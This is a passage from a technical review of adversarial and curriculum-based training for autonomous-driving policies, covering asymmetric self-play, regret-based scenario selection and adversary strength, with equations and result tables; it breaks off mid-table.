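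Other measures capture over-cautious driving more directly. The timeout count is the number of episodes in which the car neither crashes nor arrives, a failure that also appears in policies trained by self-play. Progress, the distance covered in a fixed time, shows slow driving on routes that the car does finish.

Needless braking is harder to score because some braking is necessary. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a policy's acceleration, distance covered and smallest time to collision with those of an expert driver in the same scenes. Values closer to the expert's are better, so a policy can score worse for leaving too much room as well as too little.

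### Asymmetric self-play

Zhang, Biswas and their co-authors, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, also offer the most developed remedy for unavoidable crashes. Their adversary is the teacher and the driving policy is the student. The teacher has to show that it can pass the scenarios it sets.

Each training round starts from a recorded scene with $N$ vehicles, which the method divides at random into a set $\mathcal{T}$ of adversarial vehicles and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of others. It simulates the scene twice. In one simulation the teacher drives the cars in $\mathcal{T}$ and the student those in $\mathcal{S}$. In the other, the teacher drives all of them. The teacher's reward is

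$$R_T=\underbrace{C(\pi_{TS},\mathcal{S})}_{\text{student's crashes}}-\underbrace{C(\pi_T,N)}_{\text{teacher's crashes}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\bigl(I(\pi_T)+I(\pi_{TS})\bigr)}_{\text{realism}}$$

and the student's is

$$R_S=-C(\pi_{TS},\mathcal{S})+\beta\,I(\pi_{TS})$$

$C$ is the expected number of vehicles that collide, $\pi_T$ stands for the simulation in which the teacher drives everything, and $\pi_{TS}$ for the shared one. $I$ is the average log-likelihood of the resulting traffic under real driving data, and $\beta$ sets its weight. (The paper's formula for $I$ has a minus sign, but its text and proof treat the term as a log-likelihood.)

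Leaving realism aside, the teacher scores as follows:

| Shared simulation | Teacher drives every car | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| One student car crashes | No crash | 1 |
| One student car crashes | One car crashes | 0 |
| No student car crashes | No crash | 0 |
| No student car crashes | One car crashes | −1 |

The teacher gets no reward when the student has a crash that the teacher could not avoid either. Huang and colleagues got the same effect by training a third policy to estimate the best achievable return. This method instead uses the teacher's own driving as the estimate, and the difference between the student's and teacher's crash counts is a simple form of regret.

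The reward also pushes the teacher to keep adapting, because a scenario stops earning reward once the student can pass it. When the student trained alongside the teacher, the teacher's return stayed flat while the student's crash rate in dangerous scenarios kept falling. When the researchers froze the student, the teacher's return rose because it could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. The student can therefore be improving steadily even when the teacher's return is flat.

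### The equilibrium proof and its assumptions

The paper proves that if the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, the student passes every scenario that has a reasonably realistic solution. The proof considers what each would gain by copying a better policy.

At equilibrium, the student cannot gain by copying the teacher. The teacher's driving, when it controls all the cars, therefore cannot score better than the student's own:

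$$-C(\pi_T,N)+\beta I(\pi_T)\;\le\;-C(\pi_{TS},\mathcal{S})+\beta I(\pi_{TS})$$

If we move the student's crashes to the left side and add $\beta I(\pi_{TS})$ to both sides, the left side becomes the teacher's reward, so $R_T\le 2\beta I(\pi_{TS})$.

Now suppose some other policy $X$ could set up a scenario in which the student sometimes crashes and $X$ never does. Write $I(\pi_{XS})$ for the realism of the traffic when $X$ plays against the student, and $I(\pi_X)$ for the realism of $X$'s own solution. If

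$$I(\pi_{XS})>I(\pi_{TS})+\frac{1}{2\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\pi_X)>I(\pi_{XS})-\frac{1}{\beta}$$

then $X$ would earn more than $2\beta I(\pi_{TS})$ in the teacher's role. The teacher could gain by copying $X$, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no such scenario exists.

With $\beta=0.5$ and an average log-likelihood of −10 in the shared simulation, the guarantee covers only scenarios with a log-likelihood above −9. Even in these, the student may still crash if every solution is less than about 14 percent as likely as the crash. The covered scenarios are more realistic than those the teacher typically creates at equilibrium, so the guarantee excludes the rarest events. Changing $\beta$ moves both limits and also changes the teacher's behaviour. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between realism and avoiding collisions.

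The proof also assumes that the policies are flexible enough to copy each other and $X$. It assumes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. In the merge game, for example, two learners can circle an equilibrium indefinitely.

The actual training also differs from the game in the proof. A count of crashes gives no gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth measure of how much two vehicles overlap. They assigned each adversarial car a target and rewarded the car for getting closer to it. They measured realism by distance from the recorded paths, so a normal human reaction to a cut-in counts as unrealistic if it departs from the recorded path.

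### Safeguards against an unfair teacher

A teacher's success in a scenario does not show that the student could succeed there too. The teacher has information that the student lacks about which cars are adversarial and whom they are targeting, so the student cannot copy it. A teacher that controls every car can also move the target away before an attack begins, and so appear to solve a scenario that no ordinary driver could. Or it might attack only when the student is present, and drive without attacking in its own simulation.

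The method guards against each trick. It splits the teacher into an adversary, which drives the attacking cars, and a demonstrator, which has to avoid them. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student and isn't given the targets, so in principle the student can learn whatever the demonstrator does. The method also records the attacking cars' actions in one of the two simulations, chosen at random, and replays them in the other, so that the student and demonstrator face the same attack. However, the attackers cannot react in the replayed simulation.

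### Crash rates and the effect of the solvability term

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained on more than 1,000 recorded highway scenes and tested on normal highway driving and on over 100 hand-designed dangerous scenarios, such as aggressive cut-ins and hard braking by the car ahead. They ran a separate comparison on Argoverse 2, a public set of urban scenes. The table gives crash percentages, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the final position error, which is the distance between where a simulated car ended up and where the human driver did.

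| Training method | Dangerous scenarios | Normal highway | Urban scenes | Position error, highway (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded drivers | 40.41 | 1.88 | 1.02 | 5.70 |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 5.83 |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.65 | 0.99 | 8.12 | 20.2 |
| KING attacks | 12.65 | 1.42 | 1.16 | 5.80 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 5.76 |

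KING is an earlier method that searches for attacks by gradient descent through the equations of vehicle motion. Training on its attacks made the policy much safer in dangerous scenarios than imitation alone did, but the policy still crashed in 1.42 percent of normal highway driving. Asymmetric self-play had the lowest crash rate in all three tests and stayed almost as close to human driving as pure imitation.

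The most informative experiment removed parts of the teacher one at a time:

| Teacher | Crashes, dangerous scenarios (%) | Crashes, normal highway (%) | Position error, highway (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.78 | 0.00 | 5.79 |
| No solvability term | 2.14 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| No realism term | 18.62 | 2.33 | 8.16 |
| Neither term | 16.37 | 2.48 | 7.12 |
| Neither safeguard | 1.3 | 0.29 | 5.90 |
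| Split teacher only | 12.4 | 0.09 | 6.00 |
| Replayed attacks only | 12.4 | 0.07 | 6.02 |

(The paper gives 8.78 percent for the full method here and 8.16 percent in the main comparison.)

In dangerous scenarios, the student trained without the solvability term crashed only a quarter as often as the student trained with the full method. But it also crashed in normal highway driving, where the full method's student did not crash at all. The researchers explain that impossible scenarios made the student overly cautious, so it swerved and braked violently for no reason. Removing both safeguards had a similar but milder effect, because the teacher then overestimated how solvable its scenarios were.

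How much danger would a driver have to face for this exchange to be worthwhile? If dangerous scenarios make up a share $d$ of all driving, the two students crash equally often when

$$2.14\,d+1.75\,(1-d)=8.78\,d$$

which gives $d\approx0.21$. The over-cautious student is safer only if more than a fifth of all driving is as dangerous as the hand-designed set. In Waymo's logs, Xu and colleagues judged 0.03 percent of the driving to be rare and difficult.

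The evidence that caution is the cause is indirect, because this experiment did not measure progress. The larger position error fits the explanation, and so does the design of the highway test, in which the student drove all the cars at once. A needless swerve by one car became a hazard for others that were just as prone to overreact. Human drivers might handle such a swerve better, or they might be more surprised by it.

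A further experiment did show progress. The trained teacher generated data for two complete driving systems that work from simulated laser scans. One detects other vehicles as separate objects, and the other, called object-free, estimates how likely each patch of road is to be occupied. Both learned from an expert planner that knew the true positions and plans of the other cars. Neither system crashed in normal highway driving.

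| System and training data | Goals reached, dangerous scenarios (%) | Crashes, dangerous scenarios (%) | Distance covered on highway, relative to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-based, highway recordings | 40.2 | 58.3 | 103 |
| Object-based, KING attacks | 83.1 | 6.2 | 104 |
| Object-based, teacher's scenarios | 92.6 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Object-free, highway recordings | 31.2 | 52.3 | 95 |
| Object-free, KING attacks | 38.7 | 50.9 | 97 |
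| Object-free, teacher's scenarios | 64.2 | 0.0 | 62 |

Training on the teacher's scenarios eliminated the object-based system's crashes without reducing its progress. The object-free system also stopped crashing, but it covered over a third less distance on an ordinary highway, and in 36 percent of dangerous scenarios it neither crashed nor reached its goal. Unfair scenarios from the teacher are probably not the cause, because the same system covered just as little distance (61 percent) after training directly on the hand-designed dangerous scenarios. The teacher's demonstration shows only that a driver who knew the other cars' exact positions could have escaped, so a solvable scenario can still make a driver over-cautious if the driver cannot see well enough to solve it.

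### Estimating which situations are still safe

The teacher has to drive every scenario to show that it is solvable. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead trained a network in advance to predict whether the ego vehicle can still escape. Their safety signal $h$ is −1 while every other vehicle is further away than a set distance, and a positive number otherwise. The network estimates

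$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

which is the worst moment of the episode under the best possible driving policy. If it is zero or below, at least one policy can keep its distance throughout. If it is above zero, none can. The states where escape is possible form the largest feasible region.

Data from a single driver would show only the situations that driver can handle, so Chen and colleagues collected safe and unsafe journeys from several driving algorithms. They then trained the network with an asymmetric loss that penalizes overestimates of danger more than underestimates. This pulls the estimate for each state close to the estimate for the safest action recorded there. The trained network's infeasible region grows with the ego vehicle's speed, as it should.

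The adversary trains against a fixed driver. As long as the driver stays inside the feasible region, the adversary earns rewards for getting in its way. Once the driver is outside, the adversary's goal switches to reducing the danger. The table shows results for a rule-based expert driver at intersections in two CARLA towns. FREA's infeasible ratio measures how much of the traffic lay outside the feasible region.

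| Adversary | Crashes, Town 5 (%) | Infeasible ratio, Town 5 (%) | Crashes, Town 2 (%) | Infeasible ratio, Town 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.67 | 65.97 | – | – |
| No feasibility limit | 37.5 | 35.56 | 30.0 | 51.18 |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.25 | 34.92 | 24.29 | 45.36 |
| FREA | 5.0 | 31.10 | 5.71 | 27.18 |

Crashes fell steeply, but in Town 5 the infeasible ratio barely changed. An infeasible state does not always end in a crash, because $h$ turns positive when another car comes too close, even without contact. The network may also be too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues report that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. They also report that FREA's adversaries tend to break traffic rules.

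FREA's adversaries also delayed the expert. In another set of runs in Town 2, the expert left 2 percent of its route unfinished in standard traffic, 15 percent with the unlimited adversary and 16 percent with FREA. Its driving time rose from 63 seconds in standard traffic to 66 with the unlimited adversary and 75 with FREA. The limit prevents unavoidable collisions, but it is still satisfied when the driver stops, like the driver who never merges. A policy trained in this traffic could therefore still learn to wait too much. Chen and colleagues only tested drivers that were already trained, so their results do not show whether this would happen.

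Mei and colleagues count a scenario as solvable only if an expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 percent of the route, which rules out scenarios where the expert avoids a crash only by stopping early. In ordinary traffic, their policy trained on solvable attacks crashed slightly less often than one trained on unrestricted attacks (14.79 against 15.95 percent), though this difference is within the variation between training runs. It also completed more of its route (77.84 against 75.73 percent).

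### Whether hopeless situations teach harm reduction

Excluding every unsolvable scenario may go too far, because crashes differ in severity. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s meets an obstacle 20 metres ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash, but if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy. A driving policy should learn to brake in such cases, and removing unavoidable crashes from its training set weakens the training signal for doing so.

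This argument depends on the reward. If every crash gets the same penalty, the car learns little about braking from an unavoidable one. If the penalty grows with impact speed, different actions have different returns, and the car can learn from them. The ablation by Zhang, Biswas and colleagues does not test this, because their collision loss measures how far two vehicles overlap, not how hard they hit each other. Their result is evidence against training on unsolvable scenarios under that loss, but a reward graded by severity might do better.

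Graded penalties would still give the policy a reason to avoid traffic. In the junction example, suppose good braking halves the penalty for an unavoidable crash, from 10 points to 5. Entering is then worth $10-15u$, and the policy still learns to wait once $u$ exceeds two thirds. Teaching a policy to reduce harm therefore requires both a suitable reward and training in which scenes with unavoidable crashes are rare.

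Whether a scenario counts as solvable also depends on which expert attempts it and when the episode starts. A weak expert will fail scenarios that a better one could pass, so filtering out its failures would discard the hardest useful training scenarios. A crash that is unavoidable one second before impact may have been easy to prevent three seconds earlier by slowing down near a blind corner. If the episode starts early enough to include that choice, the scenario is solvable and the policy can learn ordinary defensive driving from it.

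When the expert fails against every candidate attack, Mei and colleagues' method still prefers the attacks that let the expert get further along its route. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that training on near misses together with crashes can improve safety by up to 90 percent. This supports keeping some crashes in the training data, but the figure does not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

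## Choosing training scenarios by regret

Even without the unsolvable scenarios, there are a very large number to choose from. A driving policy learns nothing from crossing an empty junction for the thousandth time, and early in training it may learn just as little from a crowded one. Unsupervised environment design automates this choice. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. Developers build a simulator but leave some of its settings open, and a second algorithm, the teacher, chooses these free parameters to suit the current policy. In driving, they might be the road layout, the ego vehicle's route, and the number, starting positions and speeds of the other vehicles.

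The simplest teacher picks scenarios at random, a practice called domain randomisation. A minimax teacher picks the scenario where the policy's return is lowest. Dennis and colleagues proposed picking the one with the highest regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,c)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',c)-J(\pi,c)$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $c$. Three scenarios show the difference:

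| Scenario | Best possible return | Current policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge that the policy has mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late cut-in that it sometimes survives | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A minimax teacher chooses the unavoidable crash because it has the lowest return. The crash and the mastered merge both have zero regret, so a regret-based teacher chooses the cut-in. The solvability term in asymmetric self-play has a similar effect, but it compares crash counts instead of returns.

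### PAIRED and its guarantee

Computing regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The method that Dennis and colleagues devised, PAIRED, trains a second policy to estimate it. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher proposes a scenario.
2. The policy in training (the protagonist) and the second policy (the antagonist) each attempt it several times.
3. The method subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return to estimate the regret.
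4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If a scenario is unsolvable, both policies fail and the teacher gets no reward. If the policies' reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the teacher gets the most reward from the easiest scenario that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist finishes it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to find harder scenarios.

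Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, and the teacher and antagonist are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has minimax regret, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret over all the scenarios. A further theorem shows that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. At least one policy must be able to do this, and the worst success must have a higher return than the best failure, by a margin larger than the spread of returns within either group.

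Common driving rewards break the last two conditions. Suppose a car earns 1 point per 10 metres and loses 10 for a crash. Finishing a 100-metre route earns 10 points, while crashing near the end of a 500-metre route earns almost 40. A reward of 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise would satisfy both conditions if discounting is mild. The theorems don't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

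On mazes designed by people, PAIRED policies solved one maze in 40 percent of attempts and another in 18 percent. Policies trained with a minimax teacher solved them in 10 and 0 percent of attempts, and policies from random training solved neither. But PAIRED did badly on a car-racing game in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The teacher found tracks on which the antagonist happened to be better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving poorly even on easy ones. The regret estimate compares two learners, so a quirk of either one can make it high.

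### Replaying and editing scenarios

Prioritized level replay (PLR) does without a learned teacher. ("Level" is this literature's word for a scenario.) At each step it chooses at random between two actions:

- It generates a random scenario, runs the policy in it and estimates the regret. If the estimate is high enough, the scenario goes into a buffer of limited size.
- It draws a scenario from the buffer, trains the policy on it and updates its score. Scenarios with high scores, and those it has not used for a long time, are more likely to come up.

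The original version of PLR also trained on newly generated scenarios, which Jiang and colleagues showed weakens the guarantee. If a share $p$ of training uses scenarios chosen for their regret, and returns span a range of width $W$, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within $2W(1-p)$ of the best achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, this margin is 1, the largest regret possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their robust version of PLR therefore scores new scenarios but trains only on replayed ones. On 20 copies of Formula One circuits, it did better than the original despite learning from half as much data.

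They also combined the two methods into REPAIRED, in which PAIRED's teacher replaces the random generator and the protagonist and antagonist train only on scenarios from their own buffers. REPAIRED did much better than PAIRED on the circuits but still worse than training on random tracks.

Replay can only use scenarios the generator produces, and a random generator will rarely place several cars in the positions that make a junction difficult. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL. After training on a replayed scenario, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, scores the result and keeps it if the score is high. It usually starts from very simple scenarios, such as an empty room, which become harder through repeated edits. In mazes much larger than those used in training, its policies succeeded in 53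 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for PLR.

With a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, ACCEL also reached about 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the other methods trained their walkers on too many hopelessly hard terrains, so the walkers learned to avoid falling instead of moving forward, much like the driver who learns to wait at the junction.

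Editing relies on the assumption that similar scenarios have similar regret. In traffic, this may hold only for very small changes. Moving a car forward by five metres can turn a near miss into an unavoidable crash, or remove the conflict.

### How regret estimates mislead

Without an antagonist, these methods have to estimate regret from the policy's own experience. One common estimate, the positive value loss, averages how much better the drive went than the policy's value estimate $V$ had predicted:

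$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Bigr),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $\delta_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Another estimate, called maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the prediction with $R_{\max}$, the highest return that the policy has ever achieved in the scenario:

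$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\bigl(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\bigr)$$

In the cut-in example, if the policy has succeeded at least once and correctly predicts an average return of 0.3, MaxMC estimates the regret as 0.7, which is roughly right. But if the policy has failed every time, $R_{\max}$ and $V$ are both 0, and the scenario gets the same score as an unavoidable crash even though a better driver could get a return of 1. If the policy has mastered a merge but still predicts a return of only 0.6, MaxMC estimates the regret as 0.4 when it is actually 0.

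Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, measured how serious this problem is for a simulated wheeled robot that uses a laser scanner to find its way around obstacles. They collected 2,500 scenarios spread evenly across the range of success rates. MaxMC scores rose slightly with the success rate, so they tended to favour scenarios the robot could already solve. Positive value loss was somewhat better at finding scenarios the robot solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that it also selected many the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well.

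They propose a score based on the success rate $p$ instead:

$$\text{learnability}=p\,(1-p)$$

One can read $p$, the policy's success rate on a scenario, as the chance that an attempt gives it a success to learn from, and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The score, $p(1-p)$, is 0 for scenarios the policy always or never solves, 0.21 at a success rate of 30 percent, and highest at 50 percent. The method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tests the policy on several thousand random scenarios and keeps those with the highest scores. It then trains the policy on a mixture of these and new random scenarios.

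To test robustness, the researchers ran each finished policy on 10,000 random solvable scenarios, then reran it on those where it did worst. The new method did better than PLR and ACCEL in these reruns. So did a version that selected solvable scenarios by their true failure rate, which closely matches regret in this task. This suggests that regret was a good criterion and that the estimates of it were at fault. The same version did poorly when it could also choose unsolvable scenarios.

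The learnability score has its own weaknesses. Measuring $p$ takes many extra simulations, and a scenario that the policy has never solved scores 0 even if it is solvable. Rutherford and colleagues also limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. If a crash depends on whether another driver happens to brake, $p$ may stay near one half however well the policy drives, and the scenario would then keep its high score.

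### Regret that no policy can remove

Choosing scenarios by regret can misdirect training even when the regret is calculated exactly. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view as it waits to pull out. In one scenario the lorry hides an approaching car, and in the other the road is clear. Pulling out safely earns 1 point, crashing loses 10 and waiting earns 0. The ego vehicle should wait in the first scenario and pull out in the second, but the two look identical to it, so it cannot act optimally in both.

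A driver that goes with probability $g$ has a regret of $10g$ in the first scenario and $1-g$ in the second. The larger of these is smallest at $g=1/11$, where both equal about 0.91. Further training can't reduce it. The policy could still learn to handle the cut-in, but that has a regret of only 0.7, so a teacher that always picks the highest regret never returns to it. (Creeping forward to get a better view would help, if the simulator and the reward allow for it.)

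*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation. In one of the paper's tests, a policy had to pull the correct lever out of 64. The teacher could show or hide the answer, and rewards and penalties were ten times as large when it was hidden. Robust PLR trained the policy almost entirely with the answer hidden, where no policy can do better than guess. The resulting policy had minimax regret but still did badly when the answer was visible.

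The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, trains the policy until it has roughly reached minimax regret, then sets aside the scenarios the teacher has used. It repeats the process on the remaining scenarios without changing the policy's behaviour in any situation that could arise in the ones set aside. In the lever game, its policy always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible. The method requires knowing which observations each scenario can produce, and its guarantee holds only if every repetition reaches an equilibrium.

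Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to cause stagnation, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that imprecise estimates of regret keep the teacher from concentrating on a few scenarios. Stagnation may be more likely in driving, because buildings and parked vehicles often hide what a driver needs to see.

### Regret-based teachers in CARLA

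*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to intersections in CARLA. It described the scenarios in Scenic, a language that allows ranges instead of fixed values. The teacher chose whether the ego vehicle went straight or turned, the number and speed of other vehicles, and whether those vehicles kept a safe distance and obeyed traffic lights. The method resembles REPAIRED but estimates regret with MaxMC instead of an antagonist. It also trains on newly generated scenarios, which weakens the guarantee.

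The teacher soon moved towards easier scenarios, with more straight routes and fewer, more careful drivers. On 12 held-out scenarios, all the methods performed about equally well at first, but performance later fell more with random training than with PLR or the new method. The runs lasted only 150,000 steps, and the comparison covered return and route completion but not crashes. The results therefore mostly show how the teacher adapts and provide little evidence about safety.

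In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) used an ACCEL-style teacher to train a policy that uses camera images to drive through intersections without traffic lights. They represent each scenario as a graph whose nodes are evenly spaced points on the road. Each node is empty or holds the ego vehicle, another road user or an obstacle. Each vehicle also has a destination, a desired speed and an offset from the centre of its lane. The editor makes two changes at a time, such as adding a vehicle, altering its speed or moving the ego vehicle's destination. The teacher uses the positive value loss to choose which scenarios to keep.

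The table gives percentages on intersections not used in training. A density of 1.0 means as many road users and obstacles as the scenario allows.

| Traffic density | Success, fixed scenarios | Success, random scenarios | Success, teacher | Crashes, random scenarios | Crashes, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 71 | 80 | 29 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 55 | 68 | 45 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 35 | 56 | 65 | 44 |

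The policy achieved these gains without becoming overly cautious. It drove slightly faster than the one trained on random scenarios, and every test episode ended in an arrival or a crash, so neither policy froze. It also learned faster. After a million updates, it succeeded in 50 percent of episodes in the densest traffic, compared with 12 percent for the policy trained on random scenarios.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Later in training, the teacher's scenarios contained more road users than the random ones, so the policy got more practice in dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare their teacher with a schedule that only adds vehicles, or with replay without editing. The policy also still crashes in a fifth of episodes in the lightest traffic, so it is far from safe.

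### Selecting recorded scenes at scale

In August 2026, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, applied PLR to GPUDrive under the name CL4AD. The scenarios are recorded WOMD scenes, and one policy controls all the vehicles in them. They trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes for two billion steps each, and compared seven scores for choosing scenes:

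- Three estimate regret: MaxMC, the positive value loss, and the average size of the value errors regardless of sign.
- Two use $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. The stricter one counts only vehicles that arrive without colliding or leaving the road.
- Two measure how far the vehicles' positions or actions depart from the recording.

With 1,000 training scenes, selection reached 99 percent success on test scenes after a billion fewer steps than random sampling, and reduced training time by 77 percent. With 10,000 scenes, selecting by the best scores took over 55 percent fewer steps to reach that level, and with 80,000 scenes, selecting by $p(1-p)$ took 72 percent fewer. Simply choosing scenes with many vehicles worked equally well with 80,000 scenes, but not with 1,000 or 10,000. Updating the scores took only about 1 percent of the training time.

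The test was easy. WOMD's public test scenes include only about a second of recorded movement, and GPUDrive places each goal at the end of the recording, so the vehicles had to travel for roughly one second. A collision did not end an episode, so a vehicle could crash and still count as successful. The results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of safer driving.

Koprulu and colleagues also checked how the scores correlated with performance across policies from different stages of training. The average size of the value errors rose with collisions and off-road driving, because each penalty produces a large error. The positive value loss showed no clear correlation with performance, which they attribute to noisy predictions early in training. The $p(1-p)$ scores fell as success rose, as expected once most vehicles reach their goals. The distance from recorded driving was unrelated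 to performance, yet selecting scenes by it still sped up training, probably because early on it indicates which scenes are difficult. These correlations show how the scores change as a policy improves, but not whether a score picks the most useful scene at a given moment.

Selection by regret estimates also shifted towards crowded scenes, while selection by $p(1-p)$ shifted towards scenes with few vehicles. Because $p$ is averaged across vehicles, a crowded scene in which only one driver fails gets a low score. One failure among two vehicles gives 0.25, but one among 20 gives only about 0.05.

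CL4AD favored high-scoring scenes only mildly. PLR ranks the scenes by score and draws each with a probability proportional to $\text{rank}^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta=4$, the highest setting in CL4AD, the top scene out of 1,000 is only 5.6 times as likely to be drawn as the last. At $\beta=0.1$, the low end of what earlier work used, the top scene would be about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as the second. A milder preference reduces the risk of stagnation but moves training further from the minimax regret game to which the guarantees apply.

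Faster learning had a cost in realism. Koprulu and colleagues put the finished policies in control of one vehicle among replayed traffic and scored how closely their driving resembled the recordings, with 1 as the best score:

| Scene selection | Overall realism | Collision component | Off-road component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.769 | 0.804 |
| MaxMC | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.649 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.556 | 0.768 | 0.424 |

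Human drivers seldom leave the road, so the low off-road scores suggest that policies trained on selected scenes left it more often. Koprulu and colleagues say that random sampling keeps training closer to the recorded data. They add that even a teacher that selects scenes for their realism cannot make a policy drive more like a human if the reward does not encourage it.

### What these teachers can change in traffic

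The two CARLA teachers choose the traffic on the road and each vehicle's starting position and target speed. Brunnbauer and colleagues' teacher can also make drivers tailgate or run red lights. Once the episode begins, ordinary simulator controllers drive the other vehicles, so they cannot learn to cut in when the ego vehicle is least able to respond. Abouelazm and colleagues' scenarios also leave out pedestrians and cyclists. CL4AD changes even less, since its teacher only selects among recorded scenes and the current policy drives all the cars. Editing those scenes would require a way to move or add vehicles while keeping them on drivable roads.

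Dennis and colleagues define environment design more broadly than this, allowing the free parameters to change at every time step. In one of their experiments, the adversary pushed on the joints of a hopping robot throughout the episode. A regret-based teacher could likewise steer another car throughout an episode, but it would face the harder learning problem that made PAIRED unreliable on the racetrack.

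## How strong the adversary should be, and how often it should appear

Besides choosing scenarios, designers have to decide how hard the adversary attacks and in what share of training episodes it appears. In the junction example, suppose that a share $m$ of episodes contain an adversary, and that it forces an unavoidable crash in a fraction $s$ of the attempts it meets. Entering the junction is then worth

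$$10-20\,m\,s$$

and the policy learns to wait once $ms$ exceeds one half. An adversary with $s=0.4$ in every episode and one with $s=0.8$ in half of them both leave entering worth 2 points. But the second arrangement also gives the policy ordinary traffic to learn from in half of its episodes.

### Adjusting the strength

Ma and colleagues' semi-competitive reward lets the adversary's force grow with the driver's skill, and ADV-0 sets the strength through its temperature. A more direct control comes from Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*. They give the adversary the reward

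$$r=\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}}+\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}}+\text{penalties}$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ rewards it for disturbing the ego vehicle and $r_{\text{eff}}$ for getting along efficiently itself. The penalties cover collisions and abnormal driving. At $\alpha=0$ the adversary drives in its own interest, and at $\alpha=\pi/2$ its own progress earns nothing. The network also receives $\alpha$ as an input, so a single adversary covers the whole range. Guo and colleagues built it to test finished policies, but a training schedule could turn the same dial.

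Another way to get adversaries of different strengths is to save copies of one as it learns. In *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) saved copies during a 100,000-step training run in CARLA, recorded how they drove, and trained one model to reproduce that driving at any requested difficulty between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the adversary changed speed smoothly and hardly affected the ego vehicle. At 0.5 it cut in aggressively and braked and accelerated sharply, and at 0.8 it kept attacking until the cars collided. The scale does not distinguish attacks that are hard to escape from those that are impossible to escape.

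A very strong attack can stop learning because the policy never experiences a success. A policy that survives 30 percent of episodes has about 30 successes in 100 attempts to compare with its failures. If a stronger attack cuts its survival rate to 0.1 percent, it has only about a 10 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A weak adversary, however, adds little beyond random variation. In ADV-0's temperature test, both stronger and weaker adversaries gave worse results than a moderate one.

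### Changing the share of attacks

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the share of adversarial data directly, although they fine-tuned existing driving models rather than co-training them. They inserted an attacking car into scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and generated matching camera images. They also computed an evasive path for the ego vehicle, which the models learned to imitate. They then trained three camera-based driving models (UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive) on five mixtures of original and adversarial data, with the same amount of training for each.

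In the table, "collisions" is the percentage of planned three-second paths in the adversarial test set that would hit another road user. "Score" runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, safety and comfort when the model drives through ten recorded scenes.

| Adversarial share | UniAD collisions | VAD collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions | UniAD score | VAD score | DiffusionDrive score |
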